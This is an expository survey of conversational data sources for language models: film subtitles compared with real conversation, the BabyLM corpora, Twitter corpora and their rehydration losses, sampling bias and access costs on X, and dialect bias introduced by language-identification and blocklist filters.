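Film characters give orders, ask questions and declare their feelings. In the recorded conversations, people more often told stories about what had happened to them, which is where "and I said" comes from. They also used vague expressions more often, such as "a bit of" and "something like that". Levshina explains that a film can show an event instead of having a character describe it, and that viewers can't ask a character what a vague remark means.

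Hesitations were rare in the subtitles. "Er" occurred 6 times, compared with 1,343 times in the conversations, and "erm" never occurred, compared with 850. Spelling probably explains part of this gap, because "er" and "erm" are British spellings and most of the English-language films were at least partly American. Their subtitles contained "uh" 214 times. The near absence of "I mean I", which often marks a speaker starting again, is better evidence that the subtitles had less hesitation, because its spelling doesn't vary.

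These differences could come from the script or from the person who wrote the subtitles. Paulo Quaglio's work helps to separate the two because he used transcripts of what the actors said in the American sitcom *Friends*. *Television dialogue and natural conversation* (Quaglio, 2008) compared these transcripts with recorded American conversations from the Longman Grammar Corpus. He grouped grammatical features that tend to occur together and scored the texts on each group. *Friends* shared the core features of face-to-face conversation on these scores.

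But the sitcom differed from conversation in its vague and emotional language, which *Television Dialogue* (Quaglio, 2009) explores further in a study of close to 100 features. According to Levshina's summary, *Friends* was more emotional and less vague than real conversation, as were her subtitles. Since these differences were already in the actors' speech, at least these two features come from the script rather than the subtitlers.

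### Word frequencies and reading times

Psychologists use subtitles to estimate how often people encounter each word. *Moving beyond Kučera and Francis* (Brysbaert and New, 2009) introduced SUBTLEX-US, a frequency list built from 51 million words of subtitles for 8,388 American films and television episodes. Brysbaert and New tested the list against response times in lexical decision tasks, in which a person sees a string of letters and presses a button to say whether it is a word. People respond faster to common words, so a good frequency list should predict their response times.

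The subtitle frequencies and word length together explained 42.2% of the variation in young adults' response times to 2,406 one-syllable words. The figure was 38.8% with a list based on 17 million words of school textbooks, and 31.8% with the Kučera and Francis list, which psychologists had used for decades although it was based on only a million words of printed text. *SUBTLEX-UK* (van Heuven, Mandera and colleagues, 2014) also reported an improvement with British television subtitles.

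The advantage depends on word length. SUBTLEX-US explained 51% of the variation for three-letter words, compared with 38% for a list from internet newsgroups. For 13-letter words, SUBTLEX-US explained 30% and the newsgroup list explained 39%. Brysbaert and New suggest that subtitles tend to avoid long words.

Davies cites this line of research as evidence that subtitles match people's sense of their language better than recordings of everyday talk do. The 2009 study doesn't test that, because its spoken list came from 1.6 million words of university lectures, meetings and other educational talk, and its BNC list from the written part of that corpus.

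A frequency list also contains no information about the structure of a conversation. Shuffling all the words within each film wouldn't change how often each word occurs, so the list would predict response times exactly as well, even though answers would no longer follow questions. Good predictions therefore can't show that subtitles reproduce how people take turns, interrupt or correct themselves.

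Subtitles may also predict response times well because participants have heard the words on television, whether or not people around them use those words in conversation. Brysbaert and New point out that most participants in psychology studies watch more television than they read.

### From a spoken line to a subtitle

Screenwriters decide in advance what each character will say, so actors have little reason to lose their place or restart a sentence. They also rarely talk over one another by accident, since the audience has to follow the plot. Unplanned conversation is full of overlaps and repairs, where a speaker stops to correct or rephrase something.

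Subtitlers then cut the dialogue further so it fits on two short lines and viewers have time to read it. Levshina cites a Woody Allen film whose Spanish subtitles left out 40% of the dialogue because the characters spoke too much and too fast. Subtitlers also use shorter wording, such as "will" for "be going to", "feel" for "have the feeling" and the simple past for the past perfect.

Suppose an actor improvises this line in six seconds:

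> Well, I'm, er, I'm going to ring him tonight, because I, I have the feeling he'd, you know, he'd sort of made up his mind before we even got there.

The line has 147 characters, including spaces. If the subtitler allows viewers 12 characters a second, an invented but modest reading speed, the subtitle can have only 72. Removing the hesitations, repetitions and other small words leaves this:

> I'm going to ring him tonight, because I have the feeling he'd made up his mind before we got there.

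This version has exactly 100 characters, so the subtitler also has to rephrase it. "I'm going to" becomes "I'll", "I have the feeling" becomes "I feel" and "he'd made up his mind" becomes "he decided". Dropping "because" allows two separate sentences:

> I'll ring him tonight.
> I feel he decided before we got there.

The subtitle has 60 characters and fits on two lines. It keeps the main facts but cuts the spoken line from 30 words to 12. It gives a model trained on it no example of a speaker hesitating or starting again. It also omits "sort of", which made the claim about the other man less definite, and "because", which introduced the reason for the call.

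Some subtitlers keep more of the speech. In a passage Davies reproduces from the American version of *The Office*, the subtitle keeps a character's false start, "I'm not scream – I'm not screaming". No one has measured how much of the difference between subtitles and conversation comes from shortening. Levshina leaves the comparison between subtitles and film dialogue to later research.

Translation makes the language slightly more formal. Levshina compared subtitles for English-language films with English subtitles for French films, using about half as much text for the French films. "Wanna" occurred 182 times in the first group and 21 times in the second, and "uh" 214 times and 6 times. The translators more often wrote "I'll" where the original English subtitles had "I'm gonna". These differences were smaller than those between subtitles and real conversation, but they make English-language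 films a better source of casual English.

### A substitute for the speech children hear

BabyLM is an annual competition to train language models on roughly the amount of language that a child encounters. Entrants can use up to 100 million words in the main track and 10 million in a smaller one. The organisers provide a corpus with a large share of speech, because speech makes up most of a hearing child's input. For the first edition, fewer than 10 million words of transcribed speech to children were available, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), so the organisers added other sources. Film and television subtitles became the largest source.

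The next table shows how many million words each main source of dialogue contributes to three editions of the 100-million-word corpus. The figures come from *Call for Papers -- The BabyLM Challenge* (2023), *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) and *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026).

| Edition | Film and TV subtitles | Talk with children | Other recorded dialogue |
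|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 31.3 | 4.2 | 9.3 |
| 2024 | 20 | 29 | 9 |
| 2026 | 21.8 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

The organisers used fewer subtitles in 2024 because, as Hu and colleagues explain, scripted speech is arguably less like what people hear in real life. They could do this because they had learned of more material in CHILDES, an archive of transcribed talk between children and caregivers. Hu and colleagues report that 58% of the 2024 corpus is transcribed speech, but about a third of that comes from film and television subtitles.

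For 2026, the organisers removed toxic text after other researchers found racist and sexualised sentences in the corpus. The finding concerned the whole corpus, though films made for adults are a plausible source of these sentences.

Researchers have not agreed on what mix of data should represent a child's input, and *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) reports that studies differ widely in how much transcribed speech they use. The winning model in the 10-million-word track of the third competition was trained on no child-directed speech.

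An early experiment suggested that subtitles help models learn grammar. *On the effect of curriculum learning with developmental data for grammar acquisition* (Opper and Morrison, 2023) found that a small model improved when it spent more of its training on subtitles and child-directed speech. Because the experiment increased both, it doesn't show how much the subtitles contributed.

Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, tested subtitles separately. They trained two kinds of small model, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, from scratch on five collections of about 29 million words each. The grammar test uses pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of them grammatical. The score is how often the model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

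| Training text | GPT-2 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Film and TV subtitles | 81.0% | 62.6% |
| Talk with children | 78.3% | 58.4% |
| Wikipedia | 78.2% | 60.8% |
| Sample of the BabyLM corpus | 82.9% | 59.4% |
| Invented dialogues written by GPT-4 | 78.5% | 78.5% |

Both models scored higher on grammar when trained on subtitles than when trained on real conversations with children. Feng and colleagues suggest that the greater variety of subtitles helps, since about 90% of the CHILDES conversations involve children aged two to five. Real transcripts also contain hesitations and transcription errors, which may make them harder for a small model to learn from. Subtitles are tidier, which makes them less like real conversation but may improve scores on this test.

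Feng and colleagues ran each experiment only two or three times, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. The results also depended on the skill tested. RoBERTa's judgements of how similar two words are matched people's much less closely after training on subtitles than on Wikipedia, with a correlation of 0.20 against 0.34. GPT-2 did better with subtitles, at 0.38 against 0.32.

The experiment shows what a model can learn from subtitles alone, but not how much they add to the BabyLM corpus. Measuring that would require training on the same mixture with and without them.

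The grammar test also reveals little about conversation. Feng and colleagues shuffled the utterances within each conversation with a child, so that replies no longer followed what they answered. GPT-2's score fell only from 78.3% to 77.3%. A model can therefore do almost as well on this test without training on coherent conversations, so the high score for subtitles is evidence about their sentences rather than their dialogue.

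## Twitter: from a free sample to paid reading

Subtitle files rarely show who is speaking or which line answers which. On Twitter, a platform for short public posts that was renamed X in 2023, each reply comes with its author's account and the identifier of the post it answers. Until 2023 the company also let outsiders collect posts, or tweets, more freely than most of its competitors did. Researchers used this access to build conversational corpora, and some tested how complete and random the data was.

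### Following the replies

Ritter, Cherry and Dolan (2010), in *Unsupervised Modeling of Twitter Conversations*, presented a corpus of 1.3 million conversations. They wanted a model to discover dialogue acts, such as asking or answering a question, without any labelled examples. They could collect so many conversations only because Twitter, as they put it, "blurs the line between chatting and publishing".

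According to a reader's summary of *Unsupervised modeling of Twitter conversations* on AcaWiki, the team gathered 20 random posts a minute in summer 2009 and noted who had written them. They then requested everything those users had posted and followed the replies. They dropped posts that belonged to no exchange and conversations that weren't in English. The remaining conversations had between 2 and 243 posts.

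This method favours heavy posters in two ways. Someone who posts ten times as often as another user is about ten times as likely to appear among the random posts. Once chosen, she also supplies ten times as many posts, so on average she contributes about 100 times as much text.

In *A Neural Network Approach to Context-Sensitive Generation of Conversational Responses*, Sordoni, Galley and colleagues (2015) used the Firehose, Twitter's complete feed of public posts. They extracted 127 million exchanges of three posts each from three months of the 2012 feed, and kept only those in which the first and third posts had the same author. A further filter for common word pairs left 29 million exchanges.

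Even with correct reply links, an exchange can be a poor example. Paid raters scored about 33,000 of the exchanges on a five-point scale, and only 4,232, or 13%, averaged 4 or better. The team used those for tuning and testing.

For their 2017 chatbot competition, Hori and Hori chose a narrower kind of conversation, in which customers complained to companies and customer-service agents replied. All the teams ran the same collection program from 7 to 18 September. A second program then picked out the same dialogues from each team's download, so that everyone trained on the same data. The training set had 888,201 dialogues and 40 million words. The dialogues averaged 2.4 turns, so most were little more than a complaint and an answer.

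The organisers replaced web addresses, email addresses and long numbers with placeholders, since a model has almost no chance of predicting a particular tracking number. They also replaced customers' names, but kept emoji and abbreviations such as "pls hlp". Human judges gave the best chatbot 3.54 out of 5 and the real agents' replies 3.72.

Tweets are written, and *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* points out that people can reflect before they send a message. Twitter threads therefore can't supply the hesitations and restarts that subtitles leave out, although they contain misspellings and abbreviations that transcripts of speech usually lack.

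Later versions of the interface gave every post in a thread the same conversation identifier, so a program could request a whole thread instead of looking up one parent after another. *Beyond Digital "Echo Chambers"* describes collecting up to 50 posts per thread this way. The researchers began with 10,531 tweets about daylight saving time and ended with only 1,756 conversations between at least two people, probably because many tweets get no reply.

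### Sharing identifiers instead of text

Twitter didn't let researchers publish large collections of tweets. Under the rule Zubiaga (2017) quotes in *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets*, anyone sharing a downloadable dataset could include only tweet and user identifiers. An exception let people share up to 50,000 tweets a day if they exported them by hand, but this was too few for most corpora.

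Researchers therefore published lists of identifiers, and anyone who wanted the text had to fetch it again. They call this rehydration, and it works as follows:

1. A program reads the list and sends the identifiers to Twitter in batches.
2. Twitter returns a record for every post that is still public.
3. For each missing post, it returns an error. "Not found" means that the post is no longer on the platform, and "authorization error" means that its author has restricted the account to approved followers.
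4. The program rebuilds the conversations from the posts that came back.

The records describe the present state of each account. A tweet from 2012 comes back with its original text and time, but with the author's current username, profile and number of followers.

This arrangement gives authors some control. If Ana deletes her message about the bus, it disappears from every later reconstruction of the corpus. Twitter's developer agreement also required people who had stored tweets to delete any that their authors removed, but neither the arrangement nor this requirement amounts to consent.

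In practice, many researchers shared no tweet data. Küpfer (2024), in *Nonrandom Tweet Mortality and Data Access Restrictions*, checked 50 papers in leading political science journals that analysed the content of tweets. For 60% of the papers, the researchers had published neither the tweets' text nor their identifiers, and for another 20% they had published only the identifiers.

### How much rehydration loses

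The organisers of a 2011 search competition, TREC, were the first to release a corpus of tweets as a list of identifiers. According to Zubiaga, 27.3% of its tweets were unavailable within six months. Between 2012 and 2016, he collected 147 million tweets about 30 events, including elections, storms and terrorist attacks, as people posted them. In May 2016 he requested them all again, which took three weeks, and recovered 81.4% overall but less than 70% for some of the older events.

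Zubiaga concluded that the surviving text still represented the original well. His first test found no significant difference in word counts, but it compared the average count per word, so it could miss a change in which words were common. His second test is more convincing. It compared the surviving tweets with 50,000 random subsets of the same size and found that their word counts had a similarity of at least 0.999 on a scale from 0 to 1. But common words dominate that measure, and tweets about one event repeat each other a great deal.

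A rehydrated corpus can keep its vocabulary while losing many of its speakers. For the 2012 events, the same measure gave only 0.759 when applied to who had written the tweets, a much larger change than in the words.

Pfeffer, Mooseder and colleagues (2022), in *This Sample seems to be good enough!*, measured the rate of loss. They collected all the tweets from one second of every hour for a day, and searched for them again on each of the next ten days. After 24 hours 6.1% had gone, and after ten days 10.8%. For longer periods they rehydrated archived identifiers up to five years old, and fitted a curve to the share that they could still find:

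share found = 0.40 × e^(−0.0017 × days) + 0.46

The first term shrinks towards zero as the tweets age, so the curve levels off at 46%. In a separate test, the team repeated searches for tweets from 2011 to 2014 and found slightly less than half of the estimated original number, which supports this figure.

A conversational corpus suffers more than these figures suggest, because a context-response pair is useful only if both posts survive. If each post survives independently with probability p, a pair survives with probability p² and a three-post exchange with probability p³. Applying this to the curve gives:

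| Age of the tweets | Single post | Pair | Three-post exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 84% | 71% | 59% |
| 1 year | 68% | 46% | 31% |
| 5 years | 48% | 23% | 11% |

The real losses for pairs and exchanges are probably somewhat smaller. When an account disappears, all its posts disappear together, so the gaps cluster in some threads and leave others complete.

The losses also depend heavily on the subject. Küpfer rehydrated samples from 16 published datasets in May 2023. On average he could still retrieve 78% of the tweets in ordinary datasets, but only 36% in those about sensitive subjects such as hate speech. From one set of 215,923 violent tweets from around the 2020 US election, he could retrieve just 16.5% about two years later. Twitter had suspended the accounts that had posted more than half of the tweets in the set. The remaining words and hashtags differed significantly from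 those in the original set, unlike in Zubiaga's event collections.

Elmas reached a similar conclusion in *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies* (2023), finding that account suspensions were the main cause of removals that skewed the data. A chatbot developer may be glad to lose violent posts, but a researcher who uses a rehydrated corpus to study how people argue online sees only the arguments that the platform's moderators left in place.

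### How random the free sample was

Rehydration starts from a list collected earlier, usually through Twitter's free streaming interface, which had two main forms. The filtered stream delivered new tweets that matched chosen keywords, places or users. The sample stream delivered about 1% of all public tweets.

*Is the Sample Good Enough?* (Morstatter, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2013) compared the free filtered stream with the Firehose. For 28 days from December 2011, the researchers collected tweets about Syria from both, using the same search terms. The Firehose delivered 1,280,344 tweets and the filtered stream 528,592. On an average day, the filtered stream covered 43.5% of the tweets, and its coverage fell when interest in the subject rose.

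Twitter's limit on the free stream doesn't seem to explain the gap. According to Twitter's documentation, the stream would start leaving out tweets once the matches exceeded 1% of all tweets on the platform. The Syrian search matched about 46,000 tweets a day. Twitter carried 400 million a day by early 2013, and even if the total was only half that a year earlier, the search matched less than 0.03% of it. Researchers using the free stream couldn't tell how much they were missing or why.

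A small sample can still be a fair one, so Morstatter and colleagues also compared its contents with the full feed. They ranked the hashtags in both by frequency and measured the agreement with Kendall's tau. Without ties, this is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

If the four most common hashtags in the full feed are A, B, C and D, in that order, and their order in the sample is C, A, B, D, then four of the six pairs are in the same order and two are reversed. Kendall's τ is therefore (4 − 2) ÷ 6, or about 0.33, on a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

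The stream's hashtag rankings matched the Firehose's fairly well for long lists. For the top few hashtags, the correlation was erratic and on some days negative, although rankings from random samples of the same size matched almost perfectly. The stream also overrepresented North America and underrepresented Africa. Excluding tweets from the area around Syria that the researchers had asked for, North America supplied 27% of the located tweets in the stream and 22% in the Firehose, while Africa supplied 3.1% in the stream and 5.7% in the Firehose.

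The 1% sample stream at first looked less biased than the filtered stream. Morstatter, Pfeffer and Liu (2014) found in *When is it Biased?* that the sample stream's hashtags matched those of a random sample from the complete feed. They recommended using it to detect periods when the filtered stream was biased.

Twitter chose tweets for the 1% sample by their arrival time rather than at random. Every tweet's identifier includes the time it reached Twitter's servers, to the millisecond, and a tweet entered the sample if it arrived between 657 and 666 milliseconds after the start of a second. Those ten milliseconds are 1% of a second, and people don't time their posts that precisely, so for human users the rule works much like random selection.

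Twitter's free sample takes the tweets that arrive within a fixed window of milliseconds in each second, and this selection isn't random for software that posts on a schedule. For *Tampering with Twitter's Sample API* (2018), Pfeffer, Mayer and Morstatter sent a tweet exactly every 42 seconds for several hours. Most of the tweets arrived within a narrow range of milliseconds, and none fell in the sampled window.

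Suppose 1,000 automated accounts each send 100 posts a day, and each account always posts at the same millisecond. A fair 1% sample would contain about 1,000 of these posts, or one per account on average. Under Twitter's rule, about ten accounts post inside the window and have all 100 of their posts sampled, while the other 990 have none. The sample is the right size but includes far too few accounts. Anyone who knew the rule could also time posts to land in the window, where each would count as much as 100 ordinary posts.

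These findings matter for language models because the Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, kept copies of the sample stream. BERTweet, a language model from 2020, was trained mostly on 850 million English tweets from those copies.

Even a perfectly random 1% sample would be a poor source of conversations, because it would contain the parents of only 1% of its replies. It would hold one in 10,000 of Twitter's context-response pairs and one in a million of its three-post exchanges. BERTweet's developers did not need conversations, because they trained the model on separate tweets. Someone building a dialogue corpus would have to request the missing posts one by one.

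### A complete day of tweets

The academic interface that Twitter opened in 2021 solved most of the sampling problems. Approved researchers could search the full archive back to 2006. Pfeffer and colleagues tested it by looking for 90,908 tweets that they had collected years earlier but that their new search hadn't returned. Nearly all had been deleted or hidden and only 421 were still public, so the search had found almost everything that remained.

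The main restriction was a limit of 10 million tweets a month for each project. In September 2022 Pfeffer and a larger group of researchers pooled their access and collected every public tweet from a 24-hour period, about 375 million. One project alone would have needed more than three years. The total is consistent with the earlier test, in which tweets averaged 4,526 a second, or 391 million a day.

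Such a collection removes the sampling error for that day, but it still contains only public tweets, most of them from a small share of the people who tweeted.

### Who wrote the tweets

Twitter's American users were younger and more educated than the American public. In 2019 the Pew Research Center published a study of 2,791 American adults who had answered a survey and shared their Twitter usernames. Their median age was 40, compared with 47 for all American adults, and 42% had a university degree, compared with 31% of all American adults.

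The most active tenth of these users produced 80% of the tweets. The typical member of that group posted 138 times a month, compared with twice a month for the typical member of the other 90%. A second Pew study in 2021 found that the most active quarter of American users produced 97% of the tweets. About half of their posts were reposts of someone else's tweet and only a third were replies, so most could not serve as the response in a training pair.

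This concentration distorts estimates of how people write, even in a complete collection. Suppose the most active tenth of users write 80% of the tweets and use slang abbreviations 30 times per thousand words, while everyone else uses them 10 times. The average user's rate is 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 10, or 12. If the tweets are equally long, the corpus rate is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10, or 26. Researchers can reduce this distortion by limiting the number of posts from each account.

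Pew's figures cover only Americans and predate Elon Musk's purchase of the company in October 2022. They don't show who writes on X now, and later changes in access have made that harder to study.

### From academic access to a ban on training

Twitter opened its academic programme in January 2021 (Küpfer, 2022, *Collection, Management, and Analysis of Twitter Data*) and suspended it in June 2023. Researchers then had to buy the same access as other customers. The self-service plans cost a flat $200 or $5,000 a month by the time X replaced them, and larger users had to negotiate an Enterprise contract.

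In June 2025 X added a clause on AI to its developer agreement. The October 2025 version forbids developers to use X's API or content "to fine-tune or train a foundation or frontier model". Its list of definitions includes neither kind of model. A developer can't safely train a chatbot on new tweets, but it is less clear whether the ban covers a small program that only sorts tweets by topic.

The agreement counts posts, their identifiers and any copies as content if they came through the interface or another route that X authorised. A rehydrated corpus therefore falls under the ban. Developers must also make reasonable efforts to delete posts that disappear from the platform, and have 24 hours to do so after a written request from X or the user.

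The AI developer xAI, which acquired X in March 2025, trains its Grok models on public posts unless users opt out. The contract bars xAI's competitors from using those posts to train their own models.

European law gives some researchers another way to access X's data, although the European Commission fined X in December 2025 partly for obstructing such access. X's contract limits this access to research on systemic risks in the European Union, such as the spread of illegal content, so building a training corpus doesn't qualify.

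### What a corpus would cost now

X made pay-per-use, its current pricing model, the default for new developers on 6 February 2026, according to *X API Pay-Per-Use*, a guide from OpenTweet, which sells a posting service. Duong (2026), in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*, describes it as replacing the two flat-rate plans.

X charges $0.005 for each post a program reads, or $5,000 for a million. Requesting the same post twice on the same day normally costs nothing extra. X limits pay-per-use customers to reading 3 million posts a month. According to Xpoz (2026), a commercial guide to the interface, X had raised this limit from 2 million by 4 October 2026 without changing the price per post.

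At these rates, collecting some of the corpora in this section again would take:

| Corpus | Posts | Cost | Time at 3 million a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service dialogues of 2017 | 2.4 million | $12,000 | Less than 1 month |
| Zubiaga's 30 events | 147 million | $735,000 | 49 months |
| One full day of tweets in 2022 | 375 million | $1.9 million | 125 months |
| BERTweet's English tweets | 850 million | $4.25 million | 283 months |

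The first row assumes one post per turn, and all four assume that every post still exists. For BERTweet, 850 million tweets at $0.005 each would cost $4.25 million, and collecting them at 3 million a month would take 283 months, or more than 23 years. With the old academic access, one project could have requested the same number of tweets for free in 85 months.

The bill for BERTweet's tweets would be lower, because many of them no longer exist and X charges only for responses that return data. The tweets date from 2012 to 2019, so the curve that Pfeffer and colleagues fitted predicts that about 46% of them remain. Collecting those 391 million tweets would cost just under $2 million over 130 months. The number remaining may well be smaller, because the researchers fitted the curve in 2022 and warned that it couldn't account for events such as a mass departure of users.

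A research group can still afford a corpus of a few million posts on X's pay-per-use plan, but a pretraining collection would cost too much. The plan's agreement also contains the same ban on training foundation models, and it describes the plan as suitable for hobbyists, prototypes and applications with few users. Anyone who needs more must apply for an Enterprise plan, for which X negotiates the price and the number of posts with each customer. Such a contract could presumably also permit training.

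### Lawsuits over scraping

The cost of the interface makes scraping more attractive, and X has tried to stop it with contracts and lawsuits. Its terms of service forbid scraping without written permission. Since November 2024, they have also set damages of $15,000 per million posts for anyone who breaks the terms and accesses more than a million posts in a day. That is three times what X now charges for the same number of posts through the interface.

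In 2023 X sued Bright Data, an Israeli company that scrapes public web pages and sells the data. Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed the case in May 2024. X's users own the copyright in their posts and give X only a non-exclusive licence, which doesn't entitle it to stop others from copying them. Alsup held that X couldn't use state contract law to give itself that power, because that would conflict with federal copyright law. He also found that X had not adequately shown that the scraping harmed its servers. In November 2024 he let X bring revised claims about strain on the servers, but not claims about the copying and sale of posts.

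The ruling helps companies that scrape public posts, but other courts don't have to follow it, and users can still enforce their own copyright. The reasoning may also be less useful to a developer who signs up for the interface and accepts the clause against training, because Alsup was dealing with public pages and X's general terms.

X's other main scraping case concerns research rather than the sale of data. In 2023 it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published critical reports about hate speech on the platform. X accused the group of scraping tweets for one report, and accused a second nonprofit, the European Climate Foundation, of sharing its login for Brandwatch, a company with licensed access to Twitter data.

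Judge Charles Breyer, of the same court, dismissed the case in March 2024 under a California law against lawsuits that punish people for speaking on public issues. X had sought millions of dollars in lost advertising revenue, but he concluded that it was really objecting to the content of the reports. X appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard arguments in autumn 2026. The appeal bears on whether a platform can recover lost advertising revenue from researchers who scrape its posts and publish findings that drive advertisers away.

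## Tweets in language models: what filtering removes and what training changes

Developers filter tweets before training on them, usually to keep only one language and to remove offensive text. These filters reject tweets in some dialects more often than others, so they can change whose language ends up in the corpus, however the developer obtained the tweets. Researchers have measured both gains and losses in models trained on the remaining tweets.

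### Inferring dialect from location

To find out whether a filter treats dialects equally, researchers need tweets sorted by dialect, but Twitter doesn't record how its users speak. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, found an indirect way to identify African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar, pronunciation and vocabulary. Millions of people in the United States speak it, though not all African Americans do and not all its speakers are African American. They worked as follows:

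1. From an archive of 16 billion tweets sent in 2013, they took the 90 million with coordinates inside the United States.
2. They wanted casual conversation, so they dropped retweets, tweets with links or several hashtags, and authors with 1,000 or more followers. This left 59.2 million tweets from 2.8 million users.
3. They looked up the census block group in which each tweet originated, an area with 600 to 3,000 residents, and noted what shares of the residents were white, Black, Hispanic and Asian. Averaging these shares over all of a user's tweets gave four numbers per user.
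4. They fitted a statistical model with a separate list of word probabilities for each of the four groups. The model first assumes that a user draws words from the lists in roughly the proportions of the neighbourhood, then adjusts the proportions to fit the words in each tweet.
5. They selected users with at least 80% of their words from the African American list and less than 5% from the Hispanic and Asian lists combined. They selected white-aligned users in the same way.

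Because of the fourth step, someone in a mostly Black neighbourhood who writes standard English can still fall outside the African American group. The final corpus has 830,000 tweets aligned with African American English and 7.3 million aligned with white users' English.

Blodgett and her colleagues checked the result against features linguists had already described. The habitual "be", as in "I be tripping", was 12 times as common in the African American-aligned tweets as in the white-aligned ones. Of 31 spellings that reflect African American pronunciation, 30 were at least as probable in the African American word list as in the others. The exception was "brotha", which other users had adopted.

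### English tweets rejected as foreign

The team then ran language identification tools on both sets of tweets. Almost everyone who processes web text uses such a tool early on, and anyone building an English corpus discards whatever it labels as another language. The table shows how often each tool failed to recognise the tweets as English.

| Tool | African American-aligned | White-aligned |
|---|---|---|
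| langid.py, a popular open-source tool | 13.2% | 7.6% |
| Twitter's own language label | 8.4% | 5.9% |
| Twitter's label, counting missing labels as rejections | 24.4% | 17.6% |

Most of the rejections were mistakes. The researchers read 300 of the rejected tweets and found only three that were clearly in another language. Language identification tools usually rely on short sequences of letters, so spellings such as "iont" for "I don't" and "talmbout" for "talking about" can mislead them.

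The figures in the table cover all of the selected users' tweets, including those in standard English. The gap is wider for individual tweets that the model attributed mostly to one group. In a sample from 2014, langid.py rejected 19.9% of the strongly African American-aligned tweets and 3.2% of the strongly white-aligned ones.

Blodgett and colleagues also proposed a fix. When langid.py rejects a tweet, their combined tool checks it with the dialect model and accepts it as English if at least 90% of its wording fits the African American, Hispanic and white lists. This cut the rejection rate for strongly African American-aligned tweets to 0.5%, but the same model was used to choose the test tweets, so almost any of them would pass its 90% rule. Better evidence comes from a hand check of about 600 tweets that the combined tool had accepted, in which all the tweets the researchers could classify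 were in English.

### C4's blocklist

The developers of C4, the web corpus that contains almost no tweets, also deleted every page that contained any word on a list of "bad" words. The list was originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting those words. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 without this filter and used the 2016 dialect model to label the pages in both versions.

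| Most likely dialect of the page | Share the blocklist removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

In the finished corpus, the model labelled 97.8% of pages as white-aligned and 0.07% as African American English.

The list also removed much that wasn't obscene. Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the deleted pages by topic, and only 31% fell into groups that were mainly sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. The word "sex" is on the list, so the filter would remove a page on sex education as well as pornography.

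### How a filter changes a dialect's share

A short formula gives the effect of unequal rejection. Let s be a dialect's share of the text before filtering, k_d the proportion of the dialect that the filter keeps, and k_o the proportion of everything else that it keeps. Then

new share = s × k_d ÷ (s × k_d + (1 − s) × k_o)

If k_d and k_o are equal, the share stays the same however much the filter deletes. Only the difference between them matters.

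Suppose a developer collects a million tweets, of which 10% are in African American English and the rest are white-aligned. The developer filters them with langid.py and then with C4's blocklist, which reject tweets at the rates given above.

| Stage | African American English | White-aligned English | African American share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected | 100,000 | 900,000 | 10.0% |
| After language identification | 86,800 | 831,600 | 9.5% |
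| After the blocklist | 50,344 | 780,041 | 6.1% |

The filters removed 17% of the tweets in the corpus but half of its African American English. As with coverage error, adding more tweets from the same source wouldn't correct the imbalance. The developer would have to change the filters or deliberately collect more of the dialect.

The second step probably overstates the loss for tweets, because the 42% comes from web pages. A tweet has far fewer words than a page, so it is less likely to contain a forbidden one.

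### Where the dialect labels go wrong

All these rates depend on labels inferred from location. A neighbourhood's population is only a rough guide to how one resident writes, and people also tweet from work or while travelling. Users who attach their location to tweets may also differ from those who don't. The model's creators acknowledged these limits, and they released no Hispanic- or Asian-aligned corpus because they weren't sure what those two word lists represented. The Asian list included words from many foreign languages. Dodge's 32% for Hispanic-aligned English therefore deserves less confidence than the figure for African American English.

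A model trained on tweets may also misclassify web pages. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American English, all of whom had studied linguistics, to read 1,054 texts that the model had picked out of C4. The readers found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts to which the model gave a 50% to 60% probability of being in the dialect, but in only 23.0% of those to which it gave a probability of at least 90%. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or artists' names, such as Lil Wayne.

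The blocklist removed 42% of the pages that the model labelled as African American English, but most of those pages may not have been in the dialect. The true removal rate for the dialect could be higher or lower. The language identification results are more reliable, because Blodgett's team used the model on tweets and confirmed that the tweets it selected had the dialect's grammar.

Page counts are also a poor measure of whether the language is authentic. The readers judged that 51% of the C4 texts with features of the dialect were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect, including one with the line "Ball out by clicking the link below".

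### Newer filters

Developers now often replace word lists with models that score each document for language, toxicity or quality. Deas and colleagues ran 16 such filters on equal numbers of African American-aligned and white-aligned documents from RedPajama-v2, a large web collection. Thirteen gave the African American-aligned documents lower average scores, which makes a developer more likely to discard them. The averages don't show how many documents a corpus would lose, since that depends on where the developer sets the cutoff. The team selected the documents with the 2016 model, so some were probably not in the dialect.

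Another test avoided part of this problem by including recorded interviews with African American speakers alongside tweets and hip-hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters ranked the interviews above both other sources. But transcripts like these are scarce online, so favoring them adds little to a web corpus.

The language identifiers have changed too. *OpenLID-v3* (2026) reports that most large projects now use classifiers built on fastText, a fast method that represents words by their letter sequences. *DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025) tested eight identifiers on formal translated sentences and on tweets. The F1 scores below, which combine precision and recall, count only the languages each tool supports.

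| Tool | Formal sentences | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| langdetect, which C4's developers used | 99.7 | 75.7 |
| GlotLID | 95.7 | 71.8 |
| ConLID | 95.5 | 60.5 |
| Original fastText identifier | 93.3 | 71.1 |
| langid.py | 91.4 | 77.4 |

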